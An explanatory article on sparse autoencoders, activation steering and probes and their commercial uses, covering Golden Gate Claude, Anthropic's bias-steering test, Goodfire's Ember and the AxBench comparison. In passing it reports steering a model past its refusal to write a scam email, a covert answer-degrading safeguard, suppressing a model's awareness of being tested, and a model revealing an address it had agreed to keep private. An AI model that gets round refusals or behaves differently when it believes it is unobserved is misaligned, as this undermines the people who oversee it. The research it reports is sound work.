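# Feature steering and internal debugging as commercial uses of interpretability

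## Background: activations, features, steering and probes

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model is a very large arithmetic procedure, and its developers can print out every number it computes, but they can't say what most of them mean. Interpretability researchers look for numbers, or combinations of numbers, that track something recognisable, such as a language, a tone or a false claim. Sometimes they change those numbers while the model runs to see how the text changes.

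Feature steering deliberately uses such changes to alter what a model does. Internal debugging uses internal measurements to find out why a model misbehaves or why its training went wrong. Both began as research techniques, and since 2024 companies have tried to turn them into products. Whether that is a good business depends on who pays and what cheaper tool they could have used instead. It also depends on whether the product needs an account of how the model works, or whether a classifier fitted to examples would be enough.

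### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as a running total, which they call the residual stream: each layer takes the current list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. For one token at layer k,

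hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ comes from the attention part of the layer, which moves information between tokens, and mₖ comes from the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

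The list h is the activation. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, h has 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A single token therefore produces about 655,000 numbers, even counting only one list per layer.

### Why concepts tend to be directions

Directions in the space of these lists often have a recognisable meaning, though individual entries rarely do. The classic example comes from older word models, in which subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives roughly the same answer as subtracting "king" from "queen". That difference works as a gender direction, so adding it to "king" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that models represent concepts as directions, and a feature is a direction or pattern that corresponds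 to a recognisable concept.

One suggested reason is that directions take little computation to use. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying and adding, and the same operation measures how far a list extends in a given direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, regard this explanation as largely speculative. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a model can keep many more concepts than there are numbers in the list, provided that only a few are active at once. This is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical version, in which, under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, the number of features that one layer can store in a form the next layer can easily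 use grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

The hypothesis is only a useful approximation. Lee and colleagues collect the exceptions, including concepts such as the days of the week that lie on curves rather than straight lines. Whether a linear classifier works also depends on which concept it looks for. When researchers tried to recover the board from a small model trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while classifiers for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The model had encoded the board, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their color. This is a problem for anyone selling a detector, because the customer picks the concept and the model may not have a direction for it.

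### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a way of finding features without deciding in advance which ones to look for. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a very large stock. An encoder computes the strength of every feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Eh + b₁)

ĥ = Df + b₂

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f, the sparse code, is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction for feature i.

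Training minimises a loss with two parts. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term charges a fee for every active feature, in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the price. (Multiplying by the length of dᵢ stops the network from dodging the fee with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

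Suppose only one feature matters, its direction has length 1, and the activation contains an amount a of it. If the feature's reading is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept present at strength 3 gets a reading of 2.5, and a concept present at strength 0.4 gets a reading of zero. Raising λ leaves fewer features with nonzero readings, which makes the result easier to inspect but loses more of the activation.

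Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Someone has to label the other features by reading the text on which each one is active, proposing a label and checking it. Templeton and colleagues did part of the checking with another model, Claude 3 Opus, which scored from 0 to 3 how well a label fitted the text.

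### Steering

The simplest way to steer is to add a direction to the activation at some layer while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is the direction and α sets how hard to push. Everything after that layer then computes from the altered list.

Clamping starts from an SAE feature and holds its strength at a fixed value c, whatever the text. Since the feature contributes fᵢdᵢ to the activation, holding it at c while leaving the rest alone gives

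h' = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

So clamping adds however much of the feature is needed at each token to bring its activation to c. If c is 10, it adds 2 at a token where the activation is already 8, and 10 at a token where the feature is off. Setting c to zero removes the feature. The best-known example of clamping is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic put online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up.

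### Probes

A probe leaves the activation alone and computes a probability from it:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight in w and adds up the results, b shifts the total, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm whenever p exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Since a conversation has many tokens, the operator also needs a rule for combining their scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six such rules, including the plain average and the maximum, and got the best results from rules that took every token into account.

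### Getting a direction from examples

Both v and w can be computed with the same method, the difference of means. This method averages the model's activations at one layer over texts that have some property, does the same for texts that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other.

Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, and let the property be rudeness. Two rude texts give (4, 3) and (6, 1), with a mean of (5, 2). Two polite ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with a mean of (2, 1). The difference is

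v = (5, 2) − (2, 1) = (3, 1)

We can make a probe by setting w = v and choosing b so that the midpoint of the two means, (3.5, 1.5), scores zero. That gives b = −(3 × 3.5 + 1 × 1.5) = −12. A new text with activation (4, 2) scores 12 + 2 − 12 = 2, so p = σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and the text is probably rude. A text with activation (3, 1) scores −2, so p ≈ 0.12.

To steer, we add 0.4 times v to that polite activation, which moves it from (3, 1) to (4.2, 1.4) and raises its score from −2 to 2. The probe now classifies the text as rude, but we would need an experiment to find out whether the model's next sentence is rude.

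Real versions differ mostly in detail. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common steering methods: Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs. For probes, developers often use an optimiser to fit w and b to the labels, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind do in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

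This method fits a detector or steering direction to labelled examples without anyone needing to know how the model produces rudeness. The result is an easily made proxy. Because the method doesn't use that knowledge, the direction also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts. If the rude texts were also longer, and the second number in the toy activations tracked length, then v = (3, 1) would be partly a length direction, and the probe would tend to call long texts rude. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns of this problem and adds that syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing can also affect the direction.

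### Why probes are cheap

McKenzie and colleagues estimate the compute needed to run Llama 3.3 70B with a standard rule of thumb: each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For 70 billion parameters, that makes 140 billion operations per token. Attention adds a term that grows with the length of the text, but at 4,000 tokens it is less than 4% of the total. A linear probe on the same model does 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations, so running the model takes about 8.5 million times as many operations as running the probe.

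The provider has to run the 70-billion-parameter model anyway to answer the user, so a buyer cares more about how the probe compares with the usual alternative, an LLM judge. This is a separate language model that reads the conversation and grades or flags it. A judge with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many as the probe, which fits the saving of six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report.

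SAEs don't always have this advantage. Computing the full sparse code for about a million features from 8,192-dimensional activations would take about 17 billion operations per token, as many as the judge. But an operator who wants only one feature can compute it alone, which takes as many operations as a probe.

The operation count leaves out a good deal:

- **Access.** The activations are free only to whoever runs the model. A company that rents a closed model through an API normally gets text back and nothing else. It could replay the conversation through an open model of its own, but then it pays for running that model, and most of the saving disappears.
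- **Storage.** A live probe can discard activations as it goes, but training a new one means keeping some. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 4,000-token conversation take about 65 megabytes. For research this is no great burden: McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes for less than $10 a month. A million such conversations would take 65 terabytes.
- **Labels.** Somebody has to produce the examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label theirs, threw out the ambiguous ones, and checked subsets by hand. They also found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it markedly.
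- **Review.** Somebody, or some larger model, has to look at what the probe flags.

Reviewing flagged conversations can easily be the largest cost of using a probe. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which detect high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm, had an average AUC above 0.91. AUC measures how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where one harmless conversation in a hundred is wrongly flagged, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are high-stakes. A probe with those error rates would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Running the probe would take very little compute, so nearly all of the system's cost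 would come from reviewing the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations.

### Grades of understanding

Commercial uses of interpretability vary widely in how much understanding of the model they require. They fall into four grades, illustrated here with the example of a model that invents citations.

| Grade | What someone can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The text has the property | An LLM judge flags an invented citation |
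| Correlated signal | An internal quantity goes up when the property is present | A probe scores higher on invented citations than on real ones |
| Causal signal | Changing that quantity changes the behaviour | Pushing activations along the direction makes invented citations rarer or more common |
| Mechanism | Which internal parts produce the behaviour, and how | Researchers trace how the model comes to write a citation it has no source for, and correctly predict the effect of disabling a part |

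People most often skip the step from a correlated to a causal signal. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature tends to conflate: that a classifier can recover some information from the activations, and that the model uses that information to produce its answer. A probe supports only the first claim, and it may be tracking something that merely correlates with the property. In a small example from McKenzie and colleagues, a probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but the rating changed once they deleted the word "emergency".

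In practice, too, a behaviour can be easy to detect but hard to steer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested probes and steering on harmful answers. The probes did well, and the one that averaged over tokens reached an AUC of 0.982. Under one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the untouched models gave harmful answers 41.1% of the time. Contrastive Activation Addition, a simple steering method, reduced this only to 40.7%, and a more elaborate steering method reduced it to 30.8%. Ordinary preference training, which adjusts the model's weights using pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it to 2.7%. The probes and the steering ran on different models, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that a good detector will also work well as a control.

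Templeton and colleagues called a feature interpretable only if the concept was reliably present in the text when the feature was active and changing the feature changed the model's behaviour in the matching way. This evidence earns the grade of causal signal, but not mechanistic understanding, which is a causal account of the parts tested by intervention. Mechanistic understanding is the last of the four grades and takes by far the most work. If turning up a feature makes a model mention a bridge, then the later layers respond to that direction, but the experiment doesn't show what activates the feature in ordinary use or which parts carry its effect to the output. Elhage and colleagues compare reaching a full mechanistic understanding to reverse engineering compiled software into readable source code. They made some progress on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts,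 and wrote that they remained very far from doing the same for large models.

Stronger evidence isn't always worth the extra work. An operator who only wants to catch invented citations may be satisfied with a correlation, as long as it still holds on next month's traffic. An engineer who has to repair the training run that caused those citations probably needs stronger evidence.

### Three kinds of commercial value

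Money can come into interpretability by three routes, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

The plainest commercial use of interpretability is selling a tool or service to outside customers. One example is Ember, an API from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows developers how to edit a model's features or use them for classification. The evidence to look for is paying customers, especially those who renew.

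Costs saved inside a lab never show up as sales. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving users, and their work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Such a probe saves a lab a lot of money if the lab would otherwise have paid for an LLM judge on all its traffic. If the lab would have gone without a monitor, the probe is a small new expense that adds some safety.

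The remaining kind is investment and publicity. Anthropic offered Golden Gate Claude as a research demonstration, not a product, and it drew attention to the company's research. Venture funding also belongs here because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn later, and a company can raise a great deal of it before it has sold anything.

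## Golden Gate Claude and Anthropic's test of steering against bias

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and in the same week it let the public talk to a model with one feature turned up. Five months later it tested whether steering could reduce social bias, a use closer to what a customer might pay for, and got mixed results. Both experiments used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024, so we can learn little from their figures about how well steering would work on a current model. They still matter here because Anthropic was selling Claude 3 Sonnet at the time and because it published the problems as well as the successes.

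### Finding the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The activation vectors there are smaller than those inside a feed-forward layer, so training took less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. The bridge feature came from the largest of the three SAEs.

Dictionary size mattered because small dictionaries lump concepts together. The 1-million-feature SAE had one San Francisco feature, the 4-million-feature SAE had two, and the 34-million-feature SAE had eleven. Even in the largest SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. A concept was likely to have its own feature only if it appeared often enough in the training data. A company that sells feature steering would soon run into this limit, since a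 customer may want a concept that the dictionary lacks.

The team checked the bridge feature's label by having Claude 3 Opus score how well it fit roughly 1,000 examples of text on which the feature was active. The label fit the examples with strong activations well. Weaker activations also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The team then tested the feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

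This was still only a correlation, so the team clamped the bridge feature at ten times the highest activation in their sample. Claude 3 Sonnet then began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In these experiments, the team usually had to set a feature beyond its observed range to get an interesting result, perhaps because a concept ordinarily activates several related features and they were changing only one. At a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

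### A day on the public site

Visitors to Anthropic's chat site could reach Golden Gate Claude by clicking a small bridge logo. Anthropic reported that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. Willison wrote in a blog post, *Golden Gate Claude*, that its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that included pouring the warm chocolate over the bridge and leaving it to dry so that pedestrians could walk along it.

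Anthropic stressed that it hadn't added an instruction to the prompt or trained the model on extra text about bridges. A model told to play a bridge might write the same pretzel recipe, but that would teach us nothing about the feature. The researchers instead changed one feature, in conversations that had nothing to do with bridges, and the text changed as we would expect from its label. The feature therefore causes the behaviour, at least when someone amplifies it strongly enough.

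The demonstration proved less about what the feature does in ordinary use. The feature was set to ten times its maximum, a level it never reaches by itself, so the result doesn't show how much it contributes when someone asks for directions across San Francisco. The demonstration also gave no reason to think that steering makes a better product, since Golden Gate Claude was worse than the ordinary model at nearly everything people asked of it. And a bridge is an unusually easy target, because anyone can see from a single reply whether the steering worked. A company that wanted less prejudice in its model's answers would need to measure the change over many questions and check that nothing else had broken.

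Anthropic warned users to expect odd and even jarring behaviour from what was only a research demonstration, and it never sold the model.

### The October 2024 bias test

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a more careful measurement of steering's effects. The team picked 29 features from the same 34-million-feature dictionary, mostly because their labels related to social bias or politics. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) lists them all. They include features for age stereotypes, gender roles, racism, disability, left-wing politics, opposition to abortion, and immigrants taking jobs from native workers. Others relate to impartiality, balanced views, agreement, and refusal, and one is for Asian food.

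The team ran each feature at nine strengths, from −20 to 20, a range it called arbitrary. The post refers readers to the May paper for the method. If both use the same units, a steering factor of 5 means five times the feature's highest observed activation, so even the moderate settings were far outside the range seen in ordinary use.

The team measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. It measured bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability. It also used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration, and counted how often the model picked the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer.

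Capability held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. To the team's surprise, the same range worked for all 29 features on MMLU and for most of them on PubMedQA. In an example Durmus gives, the team turned up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At 0 the model offered a mix of "he" and "she". At 5 it chose "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, outside the range, it stopped discussing the nurse and talked about men in elementary teaching.

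Inside the usable range, steering clearly changed the answers. These are some of the effects that Anthropic reported:

| Feature turned up | What changed | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration answers | −25% |
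| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | +24% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |

(For the political questions these seem to be percentage points, since the team describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.)

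Some features did what a customer would expect from their labels. Turning up opposition to abortion produced more anti-abortion answers, and turning up left-wing politics produced fewer. But the abortion feature also moved the immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature did, although it didn't seem to be active on text about immigration. Turning up the feature for gender bias awareness worsened the gender bias score, and worsened the age bias score even more.

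The political neutrality feature is harder to interpret. On abortion, it raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic took as a sign of neutrality. An even split is one idea of neutrality, but random answers would also produce one. On immigration, the feature shifted answers 24 points in one direction, which a customer would want to know before using it as a "neutrality" setting.

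Turning up either of two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives and balance, tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. Raising the neutrality feature reduced accuracy somewhat.

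This result is the closest to a product. The team tested 29 features on dozens of measurements, so a few were bound to look good by chance. They also estimated each answer from only ten samples, which they acknowledged left noise in the results. But chance is a poor explanation for bias to fall in nine categories at once. The test used only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the effect would hold in the letters, summaries and advice that people ask a model to write. The test also didn't establish that steering was the best tool, since instructions in the prompt also shifted the political answers in a small side experiment, with similar side effects.

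Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone who wanted to deploy a steered model would have to evaluate it carefully first. Features are attractive partly because they come with labels, so a customer can pick one from a list, but if the label doesn't predict the effect, someone has to test every setting against everything the customer cares about.

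### Why a label can fail to predict the effect

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues listed as a possible problem that a feature's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but wrote that they had not yet seen evidence of this. By October, Anthropic had found some evidence of it.

An SAE feature that is active on a topic is not guaranteed to produce that topic when someone turns it up. People label a feature by the text on which the encoder makes it active, but steering uses the decoder's direction, dᵢ, and the effect depends on what the later layers do with that direction. Training ties the encoder and decoder together only through the reconstruction of the activation, and the loss does not depend on the text the model then writes.

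Feature labels also tend to name a subject without showing how the feature will change the model's answers about it. A feature that is active on discussions of gender bias might push a model to avoid stereotypes, or it might just make gender more prominent. Anthropic suspected something like the second effect on the BBQ bias benchmark, where the steered model may have focused so much on gender that its answers were scored as more biased.

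In a small test on two prompts, Templeton and colleagues had already reported a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much the output changed when they switched it off. A gradient-based estimate of this effect had a correlation of about 0.81 with the actual effect. In one of the prompts, John says he wants to be alone, and the model had to say how he feels. Some of the most active features tracked the words "be" and "alone". The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" represented a need for solitude and sadness.

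Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the gap into two scores, using SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They begin by reading off the tokens that a feature's decoder direction most favours. The input score is high if the feature is also active on those tokens. The output score measures whether turning up the feature makes the model produce them. After a neutral opening, "In my experience,", they compute

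P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of whichever favoured token now ranks highest, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

In one example, a feature whose favoured tokens were all versions of "hair" had an output score of 0.81. Since the model would almost never say "hair" at that point without steering, the score means that steering gave a hair token a probability of about 81%. Another feature favoured versions of "primary" and was reliably active on that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature represented what the model had just read, so a label based on its activations would have been accurate but useless for steering.

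Features rarely scored high on both measures. Those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in the middle tended to score low on both. This may be relevant to Anthropic's SAEs, which came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, though results from Gemma may not carry over. Removing the features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective as an earlier benchmark had found. That brought it close to some methods that need labelled examples, but it was still only about half as effective as a prompt.

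This filter would help less with a problem like bias, because the output score is based on particular words and treating people fairly can't be reduced to a short list of words.

Side effects probably also occur because features overlap. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, adding 10 units of one also adds about 3 units along the other. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, use this overlap to predict how strongly a feature must be pushed. They steered features related to refusal in several open models and recorded the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many others close to them in direction generally needed a smaller push, presumably because those neighbours added to the effect. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required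 push was −0.546 at its strongest, weaker in most other cases, and absent in the deepest layer they tested in the smaller Gemma model.

The same overlap could explain why a feature about abortion changes answers about immigration. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions tend to have related meanings, and opinions on the two subjects often go together in the text that models learn from. But this is a guess, since Anthropic suggested only that the concepts might have underlying correlations, and Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

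*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict a feature's side effects by measuring how consistent its effect is across contexts and how much it disturbs other features. Screening features this way made steering cleaner on new text. However, the kind of improvement and the property that best predicted it varied between models, so a vendor would have to repeat the work for every model it sells. Anthropic's researchers have also returned to the question. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examine how a feature connects to later parts of the model, though their work appeared in a collection of preliminary notes. All these methods use more information about the model than a feature's label contains, but they fall well short of fully explaining how the model produces an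 answer.

### What Anthropic's customers can control

In June 2024, a handful of outside testers were using an Anthropic steering API to find and clamp features, according to *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, a developers' conference talk by the company's head of developer relations (Albert, 2024). He hoped to open the API to more developers but announced no release.

The sign-up form for this Beta Steering API shows that it was far from a product. Anthropic offered access to only some of Claude's features, for experiments, and barred testers from using them in production or in anything customer-facing. It could also change or close the service, or remove a tester, at any time. Testers had to promise not to use steering to get around Claude's ethical training, and the May paper shows why Anthropic might have worried about that. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused to write an email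 asking someone to send the user money, but it wrote one asking for $1,000,000 when a feature for scam emails was set to ten times its maximum.

As of late 2026, the beta doesn't appear to have led to anything customers can buy. The November 2026 entry for Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) lists the model's context length, output limit, thinking mode and price per token, the usual terms on which developers rent a model.

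Steering reached the public in another form in 2026, this time controlled by Anthropic. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June, its documentation described a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Claude less effective on such requests through methods such as rewriting the prompt, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, and users wouldn't see it happening. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers were furious that they might get deliberately weakened answers without knowing it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the safeguard visible. Such requests now go to an older Opus model, according to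 the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

It isn't clear how much of the original safeguard relied on steering, or whether the vectors came from SAE features or labelled examples. The objections were mainly to the secrecy and would have applied equally to a hidden prompt. But the episode shows a commercial problem with steering that the bias test didn't address. Steering leaves no trace in the conversation, so customers have to trust the company that runs the model to tell them about it.

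Anthropic also steers models in its safety testing. For Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards that it offers to vetted partners, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested to help check how far it could trust the test results. In another experiment, it steered against the model's awareness that its work was being graded, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

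## Ember: a steering API sold by Goodfire and withdrawn

Unlike Anthropic, Goodfire turned its steering API into a product, which it launched as Ember in December 2024. In February 2026 it marked the demo and the API as deprecated, meaning that customers should stop relying on them. Between those dates, researchers published the comparison most relevant to buyers, in which steering a model did badly against simply asking it to behave differently.

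### What developers could do with it

At launch, Goodfire called Ember the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Ember ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and SAEs that Goodfire had trained on them. Hosting mattered because running a 70-billion-parameter model takes expensive hardware.

A developer first created a variant, meaning a model plus a list of feature edits. Goodfire offered three ways to find the features. A developer could search for them by meaning, such as features related to being funny. Contrastive search compared two sets of examples and picked out the features that distinguished them. With Auto Steer, the easiest method, the developer described the behaviour in a short prompt, and the API chose the features and their strengths.

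Developers could also make an edit depend on whether other features were active. In Goodfire's tutorial, the model becomes funnier only when it is talking like a pirate, and it stops writing if the pirate features go above 0.75. The developer could save the finished variant as a text file and load it later. Ember also accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a company could try it without rewriting much of its software.

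The same tools could show which features were active at each token. At the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, Goodfire's Mark Bissell gave a Llama model his email address and instructed it never to reveal the address. The model's reply agreed to this, but it output the address as soon as he asked for it. Bissell could select a token in the reply, look at the features active there and change them. This is a useful way to investigate a single failure, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold private information in other cases.

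According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, though safety researchers could ask for access to them. Anthropic's experiment with the scam-email feature shows why a seller would want such a filter.

Goodfire named three early users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, a startup that looks for ways to make models fail. It said its early partners were activating features to improve results on safety benchmarks, looking for new scientific knowledge in specialised models, and investigating how models understand personal data. Only the safety benchmark work clearly involved steering. Goodfire didn't say which partner was doing what, or how much any of them paid. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* later claimed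 that companies were already using Ember in production, but this is the seller's description of a whole platform and doesn't show whether anyone was serving a steered model to customers.

By then Goodfire was using the name Ember for more than steering. It had used Ember to build a small classifier of financial sentiment from three features, including one for "partial ownership stakes", and reported 75% accuracy. It also put the name on an image editor, which it presented in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*.

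### Goodfire's case against prompts and fine-tuning

Anyone selling steering has to explain why a customer shouldn't just write a better prompt. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024), Goodfire argued that a developer who writes a prompt is trying to activate certain features indirectly, and that each new line may break something that used to work. With Ember, the developer could change those features directly.

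Goodfire's main example was conciseness, a feature whose strength can be raised gradually, whereas a prompt either asks for concise answers or doesn't. A business with ten kinds of customer could keep one prompt and adjust feature strengths for each kind, rather than maintain ten prompts. Conditional edits would let a customer service agent offer a bigger discount when the model detected an angry customer.

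Goodfire argued that steering was faster than fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, because changing a feature takes about as long as testing a new prompt. Fine-tuning also takes data, money and skill, and the model may pick up accidental patterns in the examples. Goodfire conceded that developers should still fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, since steering only uses what the model already contains.

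I think the argument against fine-tuning is better than the argument against prompts. A prompt can ask for fifty words or for two sentences, so prompting is less of an on-off switch than Goodfire suggested. A company can also store ten short prompts as easily as ten lists of feature strengths. Still, customers might have wanted steering anyway if it had changed a model's behaviour more precisely or reliably than a prompt, and researchers can measure whether it does.

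### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for those models. Each method had to make the model work each concept into its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions.

A language model then graded each answer three times, with a 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

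score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with three 1s scores 1. Any zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't win by repeating the concept in broken sentences or by producing excellent answers that never mention it.

For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the result on the other half. These are the scores, averaged over the two layers they tested in each model:

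| Method | How it works | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
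| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe | Adds a detector's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The SAE averaged 0.165 over all four settings. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. That failure rate is too high to sell the method as a way to control a chatbot.

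Prompting also improved a lot with the larger model, while SAE steering hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that a model that follows instructions better would also be better at mentioning a concept when told to. If this pattern continues, each new model will improve prompting, the main rival to steering, without improving steering much.

Difference of means also beat the SAE, and it needs only labelled examples. Wu and colleagues generated 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, which is of little use to a customer who already knows what they want.

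The probe's result supports what Guan and colleagues found about detectors and controls. In a separate test of recognising concepts in text, the probe had an AUC of 0.940, close to the best, but steering with its direction worked worse than almost every other method. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept, detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

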